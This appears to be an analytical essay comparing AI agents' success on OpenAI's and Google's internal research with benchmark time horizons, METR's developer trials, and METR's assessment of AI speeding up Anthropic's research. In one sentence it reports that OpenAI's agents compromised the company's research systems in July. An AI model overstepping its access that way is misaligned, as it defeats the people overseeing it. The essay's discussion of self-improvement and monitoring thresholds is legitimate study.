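How much human checking an organisation needs depends on how often its agents succeed at its own work, which a benchmark can't measure directly. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), starts from the problem that it is unclear what benchmark scores mean in the real world. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their agents' success rates on the companies' own research, which were much lower than the benchmarks would suggest.

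### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's data come from sessions in which people in its research organisation use coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would have taken. It leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so if agents do worse on those, the published success rates are too high. The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

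OpenAI's September and November 2026 reports measure different things. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person stepped in, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November rates count only tasks that agents completed without help. OpenAI had also updated its method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

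OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Human direction helps to explain the difference, because an agent that often needs help can still finish long tasks when a person provides it.

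The unaided success rates rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. They also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data.

| Kind of task, August to October 2026 | Completed without help |
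|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Task length may help explain this order, because these rates combine short and long tasks, and answering a question often takes less time than building a piece of infrastructure. Ease of checking doesn't explain it, since software can test whether serving code gives the right outputs and how fast it runs, while an answer to a technical question may need an expert to judge it.

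### A change in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Such a change could raise the success rate a lot even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers go from delegating only serving code to delegating 39% monitoring and 61% serving code, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46%.

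Something like this probably happened to a lesser extent. OpenAI's September report found that use of agents had grown since January in every kind of research work, notably in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table.

Researchers also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for at least one task of more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of 2026. Those requests would fall outside OpenAI's two bands, but people may well have become more ambitious with shorter tasks too. The published figures don't show which of the two effects was larger.

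A company could keep a fixed set of real tasks from March and give them to each new model. The set would become outdated, as every benchmark does, but it would show whether success rates changed because the models improved or because the requests changed.

### Minutes instead of hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses AI companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what models can do in real research. He estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google estimate comes from a chart of success by task length that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain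 involved.

For comparison, Naam converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, using the rule that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, 33 and 41 times their horizons on real work. Nobody measured these horizons directly, but the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's horizon on real work and 27 times Google's, so the gap is large even without the extrapolation.

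Naam's second claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two bands gives a rough check. If the bands stand for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, the fit gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
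| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 131 days METR found for models released since 2023. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. It should have doubled every 3.7 months under Naam's rule, given the rise of 16.4 points a year that TechRadar reports for OpenAI's own version of the capability index.

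Naam's claim of slow growth holds for the 80% horizon but mostly disappears for the 50% horizon. The 80% figure is also fragile because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and it would have doubled in about six months. A slightly worse result on long tasks would therefore have made the agents look more reliable on short ones. METR's benchmark has the same problem. Monthly success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence about the 80% horizon than this calculation.

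Naam also had to allow for failures that are not the agent's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools. Naam's 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for these failures, so its match with the unadjusted fit above is partly a coincidence. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the size of the adjustment. If one task in ten was impossible as given, the fit implies an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the feasible tasks, and if one in five was impossible, 44 minutes. Naam says that the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much. That seems right about the level, because even 44 minutes is only a twelfth of the nine hours extrapolated from the index. It is less convincing about the growth rate, because agents close to the highest possible success rate will appear to stop improving.

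Naam also claims that the original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself rapidly, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The two results are compatible because the scenario used METR's scale for task length. Naam acknowledges that the scenario's authors expected tasks in real work to be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length.

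A month before Naam wrote, Todd (2026) argued in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters, including Todd, had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Naam criticises one of Todd's charts, which shows the best models handling tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even if charts like that one overstate how much real work the models can do, forecasters may still have underestimated the rate of progress. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's comparison approvingly as a reason to doubt forecasts of very rapid change that extrapolate such trends.

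### Whose hours the charts count

Part of the gap may come from how tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to the code, while a company might have in mind someone who already knows it. In a small test that Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*, METR gave issues from its own software to both outside engineers and the staff who maintained it, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

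If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider, an equally capable agent would have a much shorter horizon at OpenAI than on METR's chart. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 reduces it to 6.6-fold, and dividing it by 18 reduces it to 1.8-fold. The right correction is probably smaller, because METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas an issue in a large program may need a lot. Still, METR's recordings show that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

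Witkin also criticizes how METR timed the human engineers. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had about three successful timings for each task. It also paid them by the hour, which may have lengthened the times. They could earn bonuses for speed, but a slower worker still collected more in hourly pay.

Witkin argues that timing newcomers could distort the growth rate as well as the horizons, because experts would probably save a larger share of their time on long tasks than on short ones. For example, an expert might need the same 10 minutes as a newcomer for a simple job but only one hour for a job that takes the newcomer 10 hours. A model that progresses from the first job to the second has improved 60-fold in newcomers' time, or nearly six doublings, but only sixfold in experts' time, or 2.6 doublings. Its doubling time would be more than twice as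 long in experts' time. Real progress would then be slower than METR's chart shows, but nobody has yet timed enough experts to know whether they do save proportionally more time on long tasks.

The tasks also differ from real work in ways that correcting the time estimates would not fix. METR itself notes that every task is scored automatically, agents don't have to coordinate or compete with others, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" using 16 features of this kind. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

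That result shows a lower success rate, but a low rate can still rise quickly. One reader replied to Witkin that METR's later study of other fields probably disproves the claim that the exponential trend applies only to software engineering. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move in November towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks.

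### METR's developer trials

A success rate also doesn't reveal how much time an agent saves. Suppose that a developer asks an agent to do a task, spends a fraction c of the usual working time on instructing it and checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, then

time with AI / time without AI = c + (1 − p)

With p at 25% and c at 30%, the ratio is 1.05, so the agent makes the developer 5% slower. With p at 46% and c at 10%, the ratio is 0.64, so the agent saves more than a third of the developer's time. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be valuable if its failures are quick to spot. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career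 engineer and a model from 2024. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that needed close review.

METR ran two trials that directly measured how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Models at that time could already complete tasks lasting more than an hour in METR's tests.

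The second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

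A trial can miss the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, of which five take 10 hours with or without AI and five take 20 hours without it but only 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 150 hours to 60, a saving of 60%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will show no saving. Randomly choosing which submitted tasks use AI doesn't help, because the tasks that would show the benefit never enter the trial.

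Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. METR thinks the measured speed-up is likely a lower bound.

The trial's problems don't all bias its results in the same direction. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. Some chose different kinds of work when they had AI, so saving time on a task doesn't necessarily mean they produced more of value. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The trials support the view that AI went from slowing developers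 down to probably speeding them up, but they can't show how fast that change is continuing.

### A lower level or a slower curve

The companies' data clearly show less success on real work than on tests. In October, OpenAI's agents had an even chance of finishing a task of a little over two hours, while the best models had reached METR's limit of 16 hours by May. Differences in how time was measured could account for much of that gap, and the messiness of real work probably accounts for much of the rest.

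The evidence for slower growth on real work is weaker. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's two bands grew at nearly the benchmark rate, and success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also rose rapidly from a low start. Both series are short, and easier requests may explain some of the growth in OpenAI's. Reliability could be improving much more slowly than the chance of an occasional success, as Naam argues, but the slow growth of the 80% horizon depends too heavily on small differences in the success rates to establish that.

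If the curves have the same slope, performance at work trails the benchmark by a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 22 months at one doubling every 131 days, or 15 months at METR's faster estimate of 89 days. Agents would then do at work in 2028 roughly what the extrapolated benchmark implies they can do now. If reliability is improving more slowly, the delay will grow every year, and the jobs that need an agent to be right nearly every time will change last.

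## AI research done with AI, and whether it speeds up progress

AI research is special among the jobs that agents are starting to do, because success at it changes how soon every later model arrives. Better models could help build still better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whether this accelerates progress depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

### A simple model of the loop

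Suppose that each doubling of the models' ability has two effects. The models can do more of the research, so the work goes f times as fast. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes h times as much work. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h / f

Growth accelerates if f is larger than h, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if f is smaller. In the table, each doubling takes 44% more work than the one before (h = 1.44), and the first takes 12 months.

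| Speed-up of research from each doubling (f) | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 40 months |
| 1.44 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 | 89 months |

In the first row, the total never passes 60 months however many doublings there are, so the equation gives infinite ability within five years. In reality, some shortage would end the process before then. In the last row, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so growth slows, but ability has no ceiling.

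Real companies also add researchers and chips every year. Suppose these outside inputs raise research effort by 44% a year. Without help from AI, that exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and ability doubles once a year. If each doubling also makes research 1.2 times as fast, the outside inputs have to grow by only 20% per doubling, since 1.44/1.2 = 1.2. A yearly rise of 44% is then enough for two doublings, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so progress climbs to two doublings a year and stays there.

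So a company can double its rate of progress with a loop that would fade without new money. The loop in this example has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. If it had a fifth of the strength needed, progress would settle 25% above the old rate, and with a tenth, 11% above. If Naam is right that the real loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, AI's help should eventually speed up progress by only about 11% to 25%.

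### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The fullest evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research in practice comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on agents, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own, according to a METR passage quoted by thezvi. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

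METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depend on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to replicate it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

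The main evidence left in public is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reports. Almost every version of the analysis gave a similar result when METR changed the statistical method, the benchmarks or the choice of models, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

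METR's overall judgement is a little less precise than the statistics. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but don't explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If the causes add together, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, rather than 1.9 times.

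The timing fits this explanation, since the line steepens around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. One said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also saw signs that research done by AI alone will soon contribute more.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, compute for training and experiments, and data. It found no evidence of one that would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

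The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know how far the speed-up extends to messier work. The index could also understate the speed-up. METR notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks have hardly accelerated, even though models went from competition problems to Millennium Prize Problems in that period.

The estimate matters because Anthropic's rules call for stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's internal numbers. Anthropic has since written in a filing for its stock market listing that it has reached the threshold, based partly on what it expects of its next models.

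### Other explanations for the steeper line

Ord argues that the index shows a jump and a smaller change of slope. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain lowers Ord's estimate of the speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the points well.

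Anthropic's account of Mythos, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, supports part of this reading. The company interviewed the people involved and confidently attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It also makes the early part of the steeper line poor evidence for a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the case for such a loop rests on the models Anthropic built after Mythos.

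The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously. This is a good reason not to treat Ord's correction as final, though nobody outside METR and Anthropic can judge how strong a reason it is.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. When Mythos appeared, Naam placed it on Epoch's public scale and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them, while the field as a whole had not accelerated. METR accepts that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier models. It suggests either that Anthropic was catching up or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

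A company that is behind can grow quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, but it can't keep growing that way once it takes the lead. Mythos was already slightly ahead in April 2026, and METR's chart includes stronger models from later in the year. If catching up explained all the growth, the line should have flattened after April. thezvi points out that the unreleased models don't fit a single jump at Mythos either. Economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

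Rising spending is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. They objected that the redactions left too little public evidence, and that Anthropic's growth in capability seems to come from even faster growth in spending on computing power.

METR's published finding addresses only part of the second objection, because it rules out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute a company uses to run experiments and agents. Revenue pays for chips, and Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. In the model above, doubling the growth rate of outside inputs would double the rate of progress even if AI contributed nothing.

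Spending on agents also makes the two explanations harder to separate. If Claude makes research faster only because Anthropic pays for thousands of copies, both AI and money caused the speed-up. The speed-up would then last only as long as Anthropic could keep paying for more copies, or the copies kept getting cheaper or better.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

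There are good reasons to discount self-reported speedups from AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts that AI slowed down the 16 participants in METR's first developer trial, yet they believed afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%, close to the 24% they had expected. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, and for its small sample and question framing.

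Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who finishes a piece of code in a twelfth of the time may sincerely report a twelvefold gain, even though their experiments take just as long to run.

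A survey question about trade-offs suggests a smaller gain. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median answer was at least 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. A team of ten that gave up 40% of its staff would have six people left. If those six with agents are worth ten without them, agents multiply each person's output by 10/6, or about 1.7. This figure relies on guesses about a hypothetical choice and assumes that output rises in proportion to headcount, but it is much closer to METR's estimate than to twelvefold.

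Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about code quality is the hardest part of the argument to check.

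Some parts of the work have sped up far more. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yet the company's pace of progress at most roughly doubled in that time, so it must depend mostly on things other than tasks like this one.

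### How the other companies compare

If using AI in research were enough to double the pace, other companies that use it heavily should show something similar. The capability indices allow a rough comparison:

| Index and models | Points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models without reasoning | 6 |
| Epoch AI, leading models since September 2024 | 14 |
| OpenAI's version, since August 2025 | 16.4 |
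| Anthropic's version, before October 2025 | about 15 |
| Anthropic's version, since October 2025 | about 29 |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI. The last is the trend that dprkay cites from METR's chart, and the one before it is that trend divided by 1.9. Epoch and Anthropic use different mixtures of benchmarks, but their scales seem close. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 on Epoch's index and 142.5 on Anthropic's, and o3 scores 147 on Epoch's and 149 on Anthropic's.

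OpenAI's slope is only 17% above Epoch's, far short of Anthropic's doubling. However, OpenAI's researchers came to rely on agents late in the period the slope covers. OpenAI reports that its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026, but that by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A straight line fitted to data starting in August 2025 would barely show an effect that began the following summer. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its main models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems in July.

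OpenAI's spending on agents has risen much faster than its index. The median researcher's daily agent use, valued at public prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

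In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, in late November called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. An executive's impression is weaker evidence than an index that has risen steadily, though the index may be slow to show a change that began in the autumn.

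Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Extending that trend, Todd expects Claude to lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the research perhaps to be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings from its own models and covers only six months. The work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to automate, so the rest may take longer.

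### What agents add on their own

Agents that would achieve little on their own can still double an organisation's pace, and METR found that most of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI assisting people. As long as people have to direct each project, the number of capable people still limits how much research the company can do, and therefore how much AI can speed up its own development.

Researchers can test what agents add alone by giving agents and people the same budget for the same problem. METR's *Notes* lists a July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham of measures that compare the two as spending changes. One measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which a person gets further than an agent for the same money. Suppose that with $1,000, an agent achieves a 10% improvement and a researcher achieves 4%. With $20,000, the agent runs out of ideas and reaches only 13%, while the researcher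 reaches 25%. The horizon lies somewhere between those budgets, and a company would do better to use the agent only when its budget is below the horizon.

Ord's cost data give a crude example from 2025. On tasks that take a person about two hours, GPT-5 cost as much per hour of human work as an engineer paid $120 an hour. Its horizon on METR's tasks was therefore roughly $240 worth of human work, before allowing for failed attempts. A research project that occupies several people for months costs thousands of times as much.

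The expenditure horizon avoids a weakness of spending figures such as the $2,400 a day at OpenAI, which reflect how much agents do when a researcher chooses their tasks and stops the ones that go wrong. If the expenditure horizon rose to the cost of whole research projects, a company could turn money directly into research without hiring anyone, and the feedback loop between AI and AI research would be much stronger than it is now.

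### What could stop the loop

Computing power for experiments is the most concrete limit. If testing an idea properly takes 1% of a company's chips for a day, the company can test 100 ideas a day, whether its staff propose 200 or its agents propose 20,000. Extra ideas help only if the agents also get better at choosing which ones to test, or find ways to test them on smaller models.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Other projects took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, which suggests that chips were already limiting how much they could try. METR's finding of no significant bottleneck doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since a company can be short of chips and still be buying enough to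 maintain its pace.

Research judgement is a less certain limit. OpenAI's staff said that people came up with all the core ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae reports that some pretraining researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people.

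High-level planning also made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. That might mean agents are bad at planning, or that researchers prefer to do it themselves. One researcher thought people were still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last. Judgement may be easier to train in AI research than in most fields, because experiments eventually show whether a promising idea was good, and companies have years of records of such experiments.

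Checking agents' work could slow the loop even if their ideas were good. METR found in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Agents that produce more such code can leave researchers with more to review and repair. But much of AI research has a check that ordinary software lacks, because researchers can measure whether a change to the training method lowers the loss. For that kind of work, running the experiment is most of the checking, so the supply of chips is again the limit. The check is less reliable when a result on a small model may not hold in the full training run, which a company can afford only occasionally.

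Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, argued more broadly against a runaway loop in 2025, before any of these measurements. He told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. The comparison fits the whole economy better than it fits a single company that needs only chips, data and ideas to train its next model. Even for such a company, it gives a reason to expect that whichever input AI can't speed up will eventually limit progress.

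One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which row of the table describes Anthropic. If the company's spending levelled off and its models still improved faster each year, the loop would be sustaining itself. If progress instead slowed towards its old rate, that would mean increased spending had caused much of the speedup.
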